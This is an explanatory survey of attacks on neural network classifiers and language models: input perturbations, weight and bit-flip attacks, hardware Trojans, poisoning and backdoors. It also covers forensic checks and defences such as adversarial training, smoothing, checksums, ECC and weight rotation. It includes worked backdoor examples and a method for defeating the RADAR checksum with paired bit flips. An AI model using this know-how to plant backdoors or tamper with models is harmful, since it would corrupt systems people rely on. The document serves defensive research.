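Restarting a model can erase the evidence of a parameter attack, but an input attack leaves no evidence in the model at all. The two kinds of attack also differ in several other ways:

| | Input attack | Parameter attack |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | a way to submit or alter an input; also gradients, for FGS and FGV | a way to write to the weights or disturb the memory that holds them; usually also a way to read them |
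| What the attacker alters | one input | stored weights or biases |
| Inputs affected | only those the attacker alters | potentially every later input |
| How long it lasts | one use | until someone restores the weights |
| Unit of the budget | size of the pixel changes, or limits on colour, brightness and so on | number of weights or bits changed, or size of the weight changes |
| What an observer can see | an input that may look odd, and a model whose weights are intact | ordinary inputs with wrong answers, and weights that differ from the original |

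Whether a model's inputs or its parameters are easier to reach depends on where the model runs. Anyone can send a picture to a public image service, but few people can access the memory that holds its parameters. Khalid and colleagues argue that the reverse may be true for devices in the field, because changing the network's input is often difficult, while an attacker may be able to get to the device itself.

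### The running example under each attack

The picture in the running example starts with a score of +1.5. The last column gives the effect on a second picture that the attacker hasn't touched.

| Attack | New score | Label | Effect on an untouched picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ±0.01 on every pixel | about +1.5, give or take 0.10 | correct | none |
| FGS, ε = 0.01 | −0.49 | wrong | none |
| FGV, largest pixel change 0.01 | +0.49 | correct | none |
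| FGV, L2 norm 0.3 | −1.51 | wrong | none |
| Photographic negative | −1.5 | wrong | none |
| Brightening every pixel equally | +1.5 | correct | none |
| Lowering every weight by 0.0004 | −0.5 | wrong | score falls by 2.0 if the picture is equally bright |
| Reversing one weight of +1 | −0.3 | wrong | score falls by 0 to 2, depending on one pixel |
| Flipping the top bits of two 8-bit weights of +1 | −0.31 | wrong | score falls by 0 to 2, depending on two pixels |
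| Flipping the top exponent bit of one 32-bit weight of −0.01 | −3.1 × 10³⁶ | wrong | same label for almost every picture |

### One loss, maximised over the input or the weights

Both attackers try to raise the same loss J:

- input attack: choose δ, within a limit ε, to make J(θ, x + δ, y) large for one picture;
- parameter attack: choose Δ, within a limit γ, to make J(θ + Δ, x, y) large, usually averaged over many pictures.

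For a linear classifier the symmetry is exact, because swapping w and x leaves the score w·x unchanged. The gradient of the score with respect to the input is w, and its gradient with respect to the weights is x. If an attacker changes both, the new score is

(w + Δ)·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ + Δ·x + Δ·δ.

The second term is the effect of changing only the input, the third is the effect of changing only the weights, and the last appears only when both change.

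A change to the input and a change to the weights can together flip the label even when neither does so alone. In the running example, FGS at ε = 0.005 leaves the score at about +0.5, and so does lowering every weight by 0.0002. Doing both lowers the score to about −0.5, which changes the label. The last term is zero here because half the weights are positive and half are negative.

The two attacks are less symmetric when the attacker has many pictures. An input attacker can choose a new δ for each picture, but a parameter attacker must use the same Δ for all of them. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compares one weight change shared by a batch of examples with a separate weight change for each example. The separate changes always raise the average loss at least as much, because each can suit its own example. But computing them requires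 a separate copy of the model for every example, and no attacker could install different weights for each incoming picture. The counterpart of a weight change is therefore a single input perturbation that the attacker adds to every picture.

The sizes of the pixel and weight changes also can't be compared directly. The running example needs a change of 0.0075 per pixel or 0.0003 per weight, but this doesn't make the weights 25 times more fragile. Doubling every weight would double the score to +3.0 and leave every label the same. FGS would still need 0.0075 per pixel, but the weight attack would need 0.0006 per weight. A test that applies the same absolute weight change to two models may therefore only show which has larger weights, so testers should state the change relative to the size of the weights.

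### Does robustness to weight changes help against input attacks?

Training can use either of these maximisations. Adversarial training raises the loss by changing the pictures. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Pierre Foret and others introduced in 2020, changes the weights instead:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on a batch of ordinary pictures.
2. Move the weights a short distance ρ along that gradient, which raises the loss.
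3. Compute a new gradient at the altered weights.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with the new gradient.

SAM's second step applies FGV with an L2 limit to weights instead of pixels. SAM is meant to find weights around which the loss is flat, since models with such weights tend to do better on new data.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, tested whether SAM also protects against input attacks, which they had some reason to expect. If a layer computes Wx, adding δ to the input changes its output to Wx + Wδ, and adding Δ to the weights changes it to Wx + Δx. Later layers receive a slightly shifted value in both cases, so learning to tolerate one shift may help them tolerate the other.

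They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in several ways and attacked it with AutoAttack under an L2 limit of 32/255. Adam and SGD are two standard training algorithms:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SGD | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial, L2, 16/255 | 74.3% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, L2, 128/255 | 64.2% | 57.5% |
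| Adversarial, L∞, 1/255 | 72.1% | 58.6% |
| Adversarial, L∞, 8/255 | 58.3% | 52.4% |

SAM made the network more robust without training on altered images, and clean accuracy also rose. The paper's headline gain is 22 points over Adam, but the gain over SGD is 14 points.

The attack budget was also small. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 32/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR image, changes each value by about 0.6 of a level on the 8-bit scale. RobustBench's usual L2 budget is four times as large, and these results don't establish that SAM would give any useful protection at that budget.

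Zhang and colleagues suggest SAM as a substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters more. Their own results weaken the case, because adversarial training with the smallest L2 budget had more than twice SAM's accuracy under attack, with clean accuracy 4.4 points lower. However, SAM needs much less computation, since adversarial training with ten-step PGD took about ten times as much as ordinary training.

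The benefit varied with the type of network. On CIFAR-10, SAM raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.9 points for the ResNet-18, but by only 2.4 for a wider ResNet and 2.9 for a small transformer. SAM also lowered the success rates of two word-replacement attacks on a film-review classifier, from 22.7% to 17.1% and from 84.1% to 74.5%.

The mathematical part of the paper uses a linear classifier with one strong feature, which usually matches the label, and many weak features, each with a small correlation η with the label. Adversarial training and SAM both make the classifier rely more on the strong feature. Adversarial training with budget ε multiplies the relative weight of the strong feature by η/(η − ε), while SAM with a small budget ε multiplies it by about 1 + 2ε²/3. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the factor is 2 for adversarial training and 1.002 for SAM. The two budgets are in different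 units, so SAM can use a much larger one, but the formulas fit the finding that SAM's effect is weaker.

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) gives a theoretical argument linking training on altered inputs, which flattens the loss around each input, to a flatter loss around the weights. This would suggest adversarial training should also protect against weight changes, but the experiments below showed the opposite.

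### Does robustness to input attacks help against weight changes?

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, attacked inputs and weights at the same time, using a version of PGD that takes 100 gradient-sign steps on both and clips each to its own limit. They ran it on small MNIST networks over a grid of input and weight limits, and summarised each network by the area under the resulting accuracy surface.

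The adversarially trained network was less robust to weight changes than the network with ordinary training. A network trained to tolerate weight changes was only slightly more robust to input changes than the ordinary one. A tester who measured only one kind of robustness could easily have overrated either network.

Their analysis suggests why robustness to input attacks doesn't bring robustness to parameter attacks. Changing each pixel by up to ε can move the output of a first-layer unit by at most ε times the sum of the unit's absolute weights. Changing each weight by up to ε can move it by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the unit's inputs. Adversarial training reduces the first sum but has no direct effect on the second.

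Similarly, in the running example, setting the 9,900 small weights to zero doubles the ε that FGS needs, if the score stays at +1.5. But those weights are still in memory, where an attacker can lower them, so a change of 0.0003 per weight is still enough for a parameter attack.

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues therefore combined adversarial training with a penalty for sensitivity to weight changes. The best network trained this way had an area about 24% larger than the network trained with adversarial training alone. It also did better than a network trained with penalties for sensitivity to both input and weight changes but without adversarial training.

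Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, found a similar conflict when the damage was random. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and set growing numbers of randomly chosen weights to zero. The adversarially trained networks lost accuracy sooner than the ordinary ones, and the gap became clear once more than 20% of the weights were zero.

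However, the results varied widely between runs. With 40% of the weights set to zero, the adversarially trained networks averaged 70.4% clean accuracy, with a standard deviation of 31.1 points over five runs. Pruning, which removes the smallest weights and then retrains the network, had no consistent effect. At the same fault rate, networks with 40% of their weights pruned averaged 93.6%, but those with 80% pruned averaged 72.4%.

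Both studies used small networks and handwritten digits, and neither tested bit flips chosen by an attacker. They show that an adversarially trained model does not necessarily resist weight changes, but they are not enough to predict how a large model would behave.

Adversarial weight perturbation combines adversarial training with SAM by altering both the images and the weights during training. Zhang and colleagues compared it with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 79.5% to 80.1% for L∞ training and from 84.8% to 86.3% for L2 training. They tested only input attacks, so the comparison doesn't show whether altering the weights during training protected them from attack.

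### Cases that blur the line

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that makes a model fail on most of the pictures an attacker adds it to. NIST describes a method that builds one by working through a sample of pictures, and notes that these patterns often work on networks with other designs. In the running example, the FGS perturbation is already universal. It lowers every picture's score by 1.99 if clipping doesn't interfere, just as lowering a bias by 1.99 would.

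The attack is still an input attack, because the model works normally on any picture without the pattern. But it can last as long as a parameter attack if the pattern is physical. A sticker on a road sign can affect every car that passes until someone removes it.

**A weight change for one input.** The attack of Bai and colleagues changes a model's weights so that it mislabels one chosen, unaltered picture. Its narrow effect resembles that of an input attack. The error returns every time someone submits that picture, until the operator restores the weights.

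A backdoored model behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch, in which case it outputs the label the attacker chose. The attacker needs to change both the model and the input. Bai and colleagues describe an earlier attack, the targeted bit Trojan, that creates a backdoor by flipping bits in a finished model.

Suppose one pixel in the running example is black in every ordinary picture and has a weight of +0.01. An attacker changes the weight to −2.99. Ordinary scores don't change, because the weight multiplies zero. Turning that pixel white raises the original model's score by only 0.01, but it lowers the altered model's score by 2.99, to −1.49. Almost the whole effect comes from Δ·δ, the term that is nonzero only when both the weight and the input change.

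**Poisoned training data.** The attacker changes the training data, so the bad weights are the ones the owner intended to deploy. The attacker doesn't change the finished model and may not need to change any later input. If the poisoning plants a backdoor, however, the attacker still has to add the trigger to an input later.

Altered hardware or code can make a network give a wrong answer even when its inputs are clean and its weights are correct. In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) simulated an attacker who adds circuits to a chip during manufacturing. The attacker picks a trigger picture, works out which neurons to disturb to change its label, and designs a circuit that disturbs them only when the network's internal values match those the picture produces. On seven-layer MNIST networks, altering an average of 0.03% of the neurons in the fifth hidden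 layer was enough to change the trigger picture's label, and running the test pictures didn't reveal the alteration.

### How NIST and MITRE classify these attacks

NIST calls input attacks "evasion" and places them in the deployment stage. It describes model poisoning as directly modifying a trained model, but places it in the training stage. It lists model poisoning under availability, integrity and supply-chain attacks. By this scheme, a weight change that ruins a model's overall accuracy is an availability attack, and one that changes the model's label for a single picture is an integrity attack.

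Bit flips in a deployed model fit this scheme awkwardly because they modify the model directly, but after training has finished. NIST also leaves attacks on the platform that runs a model to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies, so an analyst could reasonably classify Rowhammer bit flips there instead.

ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US non-profit MITRE, lists techniques that an attacker may combine. For input attacks, *Craft Adversarial Data* covers making the altered input, including changes that people can see. Its subtype *Manual Modification* covers changes made by hand through trial and error, so it is the closest match for a simple semantic attack. *Evade AI Model* covers using the altered input to avoid correct identification.

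MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model* is the general entry for changes to a model, and it describes those changes as persistent. Its subtype, *Poison AI Model*, includes direct edits to the weights, further training and training on poisoned data, so a report that cites only this subtype does not establish whether someone edited the finished model. A separate entry, *Poison Training Data*, covers tampering with the data.

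| Case | NIST | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| FGS or FGV | evasion | Craft Adversarial Data |
| Colour changes by trial and error | evasion | Manual Modification |
| Universal perturbation | evasion | Craft Adversarial Data |
| Direct change to the weights | model poisoning | Poison AI Model |
| Backdoor from a direct weight change | model poisoning | Poison AI Model, then Insert Backdoor Trigger |
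| Backdoor from training data | backdoor poisoning | Poison Training Data, then Insert Backdoor Trigger |
| Poisoned data without a trigger | data poisoning or targeted poisoning | Poison Training Data |

In MITRE ATLAS, *Erode AI Model Integrity* means sending adversarial inputs over time until people lose confidence in the system. The name can be misread as referring to damage to the weights.

### Working out which attack occurred

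Suppose a deployed classifier gives a wrong answer that nobody can explain. Before restarting anything, the operator should save the original input file, the exact array of numbers that reached the network, the output scores and a copy of the weights in memory. Three checks then narrow down the cause:

1. **Compare the weights in memory with a trusted checksum.** A checksum is a short code computed from data, and flipping even one bit will almost certainly change a cryptographic one. Compute the trusted checksum when the model is approved, on weights in the same number format and order as in memory, and store it where an attacker can't replace it. Run the comparison on another machine, since an attacker who controls the suspect one could fake the result.
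2. **Replay the same input on a clean copy.** Load the approved weights on separate hardware with trusted code and the same settings. Replay both the saved array and the original file, because a difference between them points to the preprocessing.
3. **Run known inputs on the suspect copy.** Use pictures for which the clean model's scores are on record, and compare the scores as well as the labels. Allow for tiny rounding differences between machines.

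The checks have eight possible combinations of results:

| Weights match? | Clean copy on the same input | Suspect copy on known inputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | wrong | normal | input attack, ordinary error or poisoned training data |
| Yes | wrong | abnormal | one of those three, plus a separate fault in the code or hardware |
| Yes | right | normal | a brief fault that has passed, different preprocessing, or a hardware Trojan |
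| Yes | right | abnormal | altered code, faulty hardware or wrong settings |
| No | right | normal | weight change aimed at a few inputs, or a backdoor |
| No | right | abnormal | widespread damage to the weights |
| No | wrong | normal | input attack, ordinary error or poisoned data, plus a weight change that didn't cause this error |
| No | wrong | abnormal | an input that fails even on the clean model, plus damaged weights |

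**When the weights match and the clean copy makes the same mistake,** the operator still has to tell an input attack from an ordinary error. If the original picture is available, subtracting it from the suspect one may reveal an attack. FGS changes nearly every pixel by the same amount, while a stored FGV picture may differ in only a few places. Without the original, the operator can test other photographs of the same object. If the model gets those wrong too, an ordinary error is more likely. A long series of nearly identical pictures from one user in the server logs suggests that someone was searching for a failure.

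Poisoned training data gives the same result, because the approved weights are bad. A model trained on separate, trusted data is a better comparison. NIST also describes poison forensics, which traces a known attack back to the training examples responsible.

**When the weights differ but the outputs on known inputs look normal,** the operator should suspect a backdoor or a change aimed at one picture. To tell which, the operator can copy any unusual patch from the suspect input onto several ordinary pictures and run them through both the suspect model and a clean copy. If only the suspect model gives them all the same wrong label, the patch is a trigger. Not finding such a patch doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a trigger can be spread invisibly over the whole picture.

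The known-input check is much more sensitive when it compares scores instead of labels. The ImageNet attack of Bai and colleagues lowered accuracy on other pictures so little that a test of 100 labels would probably miss it. But it changed the last-layer weights of two classes, which should shift those two classes' scores on most pictures. The one-pixel backdoor in the running example doesn't change the scores on any ordinary picture, so comparing scores would miss it, but the checksum would detect it.

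**A mismatch proves that the weights changed, but not that someone attacked them.** The cause could be an unrecorded update or a memory error. Liu and Chen found that random bit flips occasionally do severe damage to a language model, so severe damage doesn't prove an attack either. Comparing the suspect weights with the originals helps narrow down the cause. Small changes to thousands of weights suggest further training or an edited file, while a few large changes suggest bit flips.

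To find which change caused the error, the operator can apply the changes one at a time to a clean copy of the model and rerun the suspect input each time. If no single change reproduces the error, the operator can apply them in groups. If the error appears only when a particular bit is flipped, that is strong evidence that the flip caused it, but access records and hardware logs are better evidence of whether someone flipped the bit on purpose.

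## Choosing defences for each kind of attack

The choice of defence depends on which attack the operator expects, because hardly any defence protects against both altered inputs and altered weights. Protecting against altered inputs requires changing how the model responds to images, while protecting against altered weights requires keeping the stored numbers correct or limiting the harm when they are wrong.

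### Gradient attacks: adversarial training

In adversarial training, the trainer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked pictures. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) presents this as a min-max problem, following Mądry and colleagues:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of J(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ within the budget ε ].

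The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the trainer's. Nobody can find the exact maximum for a deep network, so trainers approximate it with PGD:

1. Run PGD on a batch of pictures, using the current weights.
2. Compute the loss on the altered pictures and its gradient with respect to the weights.
3. Change the weights to lower that loss, and move on to the next batch.

The main cost to users is lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. Bunzel measured it for 186 robust models by comparing them with ordinary ones. The last column below covers only the robust models for which an ordinary model of exactly the same design has a known accuracy:

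| Pictures and budget | Average clean accuracy | Average accuracy under AutoAttack | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

Some robust models had extra training data, so the loss with equal data may be larger.

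Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm the resulting errors do. Suppose an ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets every attacked picture wrong. With the averages in the first row, adversarial training reduces total errors only if attackers alter more than about 13% of the pictures. If an error on an attacked picture does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about 0.15%.

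Adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of input changes used in training. Networks trained against L∞ attacks still fail on images with shifted colours, and small adversarially trained networks tolerated changes to their weights less well than ordinary networks did.

### Why training on one-step examples can collapse

Ten-step PGD adds ten forward and backward passes to every batch. FGS adds only one, but it can lead to catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness to PGD described earlier.

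The loss on FGS examples can fall either because the network has become robust to all perturbations within the budget, or because its loss surface has bent so that the single step no longer reaches an image that fools it. In the second case, the network is in effect training on clean images. Its clean accuracy rises, so nothing in the training log looks wrong.

To find out why training doesn't correct the problem, Pan saved the weights every 100 batches, along with their running average, and then moved in a straight line from the average to the saved weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along every such line, but after the collapse, the same movement removed 69% to 77% of the accuracy under PGD. The training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back towards the robust region.

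The running average changes slowly because the latest 100 batches make up only about 5% of it. While the current weights fell from 44% to 11% accuracy under PGD over 100 batches, the averaged weights stayed between 44% and 46%. Pan's remedy is to check accuracy under ten-step PGD after each pass through the data, and to replace the current weights with the average if accuracy is more than 8 points below its best.

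The threshold matters a good deal. Healthy runs never dipped by more than 6.5 points, and every collapse began with a dip of at least 9.6. In one run, a threshold of 8 points gave a final accuracy of 50.61% under AutoAttack. A threshold of 10 delayed the reset by one pass. The average was already damaged by then, and final accuracy was 7.94%.

The reset works only if the average it returns to is robust, so it can't fix plain FGS training, in which the average drifts too. Pan combined the reset with a penalty on differences between the model's outputs for clean and attacked pictures. The check can also miss a collapse. In one run, the PGD score on the validation pictures stayed high while robustness on the test set disappeared.

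*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers another explanation, in which the network overfits to the perturbation as it would to a backdoor trigger. This may be compatible with Pan's account, which mainly explains why the damage persists rather than what the network has learned.

Other remedies change the attack or the loss. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than 20 training methods without extra data. These are some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

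| Training method | What it changes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGS | nothing | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM-RS | starts from random noise | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | uses larger noise, without clipping | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | penalises gradients that differ between nearby points | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 min |
| FGSM-PGI | starts from perturbations found earlier in training | 79.7% | 49.9% | 44 min |
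| NuAT | penalises different outputs for clean and attacked pictures | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 min |
| PGD | takes many steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | takes many steps and averages the weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |

The FGS result looks respectable because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best under PGD on validation images, and that version would normally come from before any collapse.

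They conclude that good one-step methods can match or beat PGD training. The last row is the fair comparison, because the one-step methods also used weight averaging and the plain PGD run apparently didn't. NuAT comes within 0.4 points of that row in less than half the time. Pan's method reached 50.45% in about 63 minutes.

A method that does well on CIFAR-10 may fail on harder data. On CIFAR-100, NuAT had 14.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 26.9% for PGD with weight averaging. FGSM-RS is unreliable even on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.3 points over three runs. Anyone using one-step training should therefore test several training runs on their own data with a strong attack.

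The rounding problem that weakens attacks on large batches could also affect training. Redgrave and Crum argue that it may reduce a model's true robustness, though they didn't train any models to check. A trainer can sum the losses when computing the attack and still average them when updating the weights.

### Noise: augmentation and randomised smoothing

The simplest defence against noise is augmentation, which adds fresh random noise to the training pictures and needs almost no extra computation. It works best on the type of noise used in training, and it made almost no difference to errors under FGS in the 2014 experiments.

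Randomised smoothing also uses noise when the model is in use, and it gives a mathematical guarantee against small directed changes:

1. Make many copies of the input picture and add separate Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to each.
2. Classify every copy.
3. Return the most common label.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no perturbation with an L2 norm below R can change the smoothed classifier's label, where

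R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here p₁ is a lower limit on the probability of the most common label under noise, p₂ is an upper limit on the probability of any other label, and Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into standard deviations. If the tester estimates only p₁ and sets p₂ = 1 − p₁, the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p₁).

Suppose σ is 0.25 and 990 of 1,000 noisy copies are labelled "panda". The true probability of that label could be lower than 0.99, but with 99.9% confidence it is at least about 0.976, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.98 ≈ 0.49. Using 0.99 in the formula would give 0.58. Even if all 1,000 copies were labelled "panda", the radius would be only 0.62. A radius of 0.95 would need about 100,000 copies, all with the same label.

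The guarantee holds against every attack within the radius, including attacks not yet invented, so gradient masking can't inflate it. But the radius is small. Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of ImageNet pictures at an L2 radius of 0.5. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture, a perturbation of that size changes each value by about a third of one 8-bit level. An L∞ attack with a budget of 4/255 can go far outside the certified radius.

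Smoothing doesn't necessarily make a model harder to fool. In the running example, noise with σ = 0.1 leaves the correct label on about 93.2% of draws. The formula then gives R = 0.1 × 1.49 ≈ 0.149, the same distance at which FGV changes the label without smoothing. The noise is symmetric and the classifier is linear, so smoothing doesn't move the boundary.

### Visible changes: generalised adversarial training

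Tsai and colleagues extended adversarial training to the five visible changes described earlier (hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation), together with L∞ perturbations. Their generalised adversarial training (GAT) searches for a damaging combination x′ and minimises

loss on the clean picture + (1/λ) × difference between the model's outputs for x′ and x,

where λ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. Pan and Yao use the abbreviation GAT for an unrelated method, guided adversarial training.

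Tsai and colleagues tested networks of the same design, a wide ResNet, on CIFAR-10. The L∞ attack had a budget of 8/255:

| Training | No attack | Five changes, random order | Five changes, searched order | Five changes and L∞, searched order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 53.5% | 34.2% | 0% |
| L∞ adversarial training | 84.9% | 37.2% | 11.5% | 7.6% |
| GAT from scratch | 84.6% | 70.6% | 60.8% | 37.1% |
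| GAT, starting from the L∞-trained network | 84.7% | 72.7% | 64.0% | 45.5% |

GAT lowers clean accuracy by more than 9 points compared with ordinary training, but hardly at all compared with L∞ training. For someone who already accepts the accuracy loss from L∞ training, continuing with GAT seems worthwhile, although the extra search takes computing time.

These results don't show whether GAT protects against changes left out of training, because every attack in the table uses changes that GAT trained on. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022), the fuller version of the work, adds ImageNet and reports robustness to each tested change and to combinations of them, but its results still cover only a fixed list of changes.

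In the 2021 comparison, a ResNet-50 given perceptual adversarial training, which Cassidy Laidlaw and others designed for unseen attacks, had at most 22.5% accuracy on the five changes in searched order, compared with 47.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Training on one family of changes can therefore make a network less accurate on another. A tester should reserve at least one realistic change, such as recolouring a single region, for the final test.

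### Parameter changes: checksums and reloading

A checksum can reveal changed weights, and the operator can then reload a trusted copy. This preserves the model's accuracy, but damaged weights can still cause wrong answers between checks. If checks run every ten minutes, an attack at a random moment goes undetected for five minutes on average.

Continuous checking requires a faster checksum, which may be easier to defeat. *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) summarises how two such methods perform on a ResNet-18. RADAR stores two bits for each group of weights and detects 96.1% of attacks, with less than 1% extra computation. HASHTAG compares hashes of the network and detects 100%, with 0.01% extra computation. The developers of the two methods reported these rates.

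Liu and Chen tested RADAR on language models and found an easy way to evade it. For each of three single-bit flips known to ruin a model, they flipped a second bit in the same group so that the checksum stayed the same. A cryptographic checksum of all the weights would prevent this, because nobody knows how to choose a second flip that would leave such a checksum unchanged.

RADAR also failed in all 1,000 trials on each of four models when Liu and Chen flipped 0.03% of all bits at random. It failed because it suppresses damaged groups instead of restoring them, and at that rate about 71% of groups of 512 weights contain at least one flip. Reloading the original weights would have avoided the problem.

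On an NVIDIA H200, RADAR slowed the processing of a long prompt by 2% to 5%, but it more than doubled the time to generate each token on the two larger models. A full check every few minutes would add less overhead. The operator must protect the trusted copy as carefully as its checksum, because reloading a file that the attacker has edited would restore the attack.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory (ECC) repairs isolated bit flips before the model uses the damaged weights. NVIDIA's workstation cards appear to store 2 bytes of check data for every 32 bytes of ordinary data, which takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 gigabytes on a 48-gigabyte card. In their work on GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues put the slowdown from ECC at up to 10%.

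ECC would correct most Rowhammer flips, even from the strongest attack. In the GPUThor experiments, Lin and colleagues caused about 189,000 flips on four cards with ECC off. Only 387 small groups of memory had two flips and two groups had three, so ECC would have corrected more than 99% of the flips. The rest can still crash the GPU or, rarely, let an attacker take control, as described earlier.

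The GPU counts corrected errors, and a sudden rise in that count may reveal an attack before it succeeds. ECC does not protect against an edited model file, because the memory computes new check data for whatever a program writes.

### Encoding the weights

Velčický and colleagues store each integer weight as a longer string of bits, chosen so that any two valid strings differ in at least three places. Flipping one or two bits produces an invalid string, which the decoder can detect.

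In ordinary 4-bit storage, 5 is 0101 and −3 is 1101, so flipping the top bit turns one into the other. In the 7-bit code, 5 is 0101110 and −3 is 1010001, which differ in all seven places. The code protects the top bit most because attacks usually flip that one.

For 8-bit weights, the shortest code uses 12 bits, so it takes 50% more memory. For 4-bit weights, the memory overhead is 75% to 125%. The encoding doesn't change accuracy or require retraining. Velčický and colleagues report that Rakin and colleagues' bit search needed an average of 19 flips to ruin an unprotected 8-bit ResNet-20, and 223 to ruin one protected by the 12-bit code.

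The second figure probably overstates the protection. It is the number of flips that the weight changes found on the unprotected model would need in the new code. The code guarantees a minimum of only three flips per changed weight, so an attacker who knew the code could choose changes that need fewer flips. In the 7-bit code, turning 5 into −8 takes three flips, while the smaller change from 5 to −3 takes seven.

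Another calculation in the paper understates the protection. Velčický and colleagues estimate that the quickest attack on a protected model would take 11 seconds at a Rowhammer speed of 0.31 flips per second, but they multiplied the number of flips by the speed instead of dividing by it. The attack needs about 36 flips, which would take nearly two minutes and leave more time for a check.

### Rotating a language model's weights

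The damaging flips that Liu and Chen traced in language models affected weights that multiply unusually large internal values. Their 2026 defence, Rotated Robustness (RoR), spreads those values out. If a layer multiplies its input X by weights W, then for any rotation Q,

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW).

The operator computes QᵀW once and stores it in place of W, and the model applies Q to the layer's input each time it runs. The output is the same apart from rounding. A value of 6 spread evenly over 512 positions contributes 6/√512 ≈ 0.27 to each, so a flipped weight is no longer multiplied by one huge value.

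Liu and Chen reran the bit search of Rakin and colleagues on the rotated weights of eight models. With RoR, two small models exceeded a perplexity of 100 after 79 and 99 flips, compared with 2 to 18 for the undefended models. The other six were still below that perplexity after 100 flips. An existing rotation designed to improve low-precision storage did about as well on the five largest models, so most of the benefit for those models seems to come from rotation in general.

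RoR also had no failures in 1,000 trials with random flips on each of four models. This is strong evidence that RoR protects Qwen2.5-7B, which failed in 3.4% of trials without a defence. The other three models failed in only 0.1% or 0.2% of trials without one, so their perfect results with RoR could easily be luck.

RoR's overhead is modest. It increased storage by less than 0.6%, prompt processing time by 5% to 14% and the time to generate a token by 0.5% to 10%.

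RoR protects only the 8-bit weights in a model's main matrices. The tests did not cover attacks on the word embeddings, normalisation parameters or the step sizes that convert integers into weights. They also left out floating-point weights, where a bit flip can multiply a weight by 65,536 or more. RoR would probably not stop such a flip, because spreading a value over 512 positions reduces its effect by a factor of only about 23. Liu and Chen measured general damage and did not test attempts to plant one chosen false answer.

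### Which defence covers which attack

In this table, "worked" and "failed" are based on experiments or, for smoothing, a proof. "Untested" means that none of the studies discussed here tried the combination, though others may have. "No effect" is deduced from how the defence works. An operator who expects attacks on both inputs and weights needs at least one defence for each.

| Defence | Gradient attacks on inputs | Random noise | Visible changes | Bit flips | Edited model file |
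|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ adversarial training | worked within the trained budget | mixed results | failed | untested | failed on small networks |
| Noise augmentation | failed in most tests | worked, mainly on similar noise | untested | untested | untested |
| Randomised smoothing | worked within a small L2 radius | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Generalised adversarial training | worked, in combination with visible changes | untested | worked for the five trained changes; others untested | untested | untested |
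| Checksum and reload | no effect | no effect | no effect | detection worked; RADAR failed against a prepared attacker | untested, but a full cryptographic check should detect it |
| Error-correcting memory | no effect | no effect | no effect | worked on single flips; failed on some multiple flips | no effect |
| DeepNcode | no effect | no effect | no effect | untested against attacks designed for it | no effect |
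| RoR | no effect | no effect | no effect | worked for 8-bit weights in the main matrices | untested |
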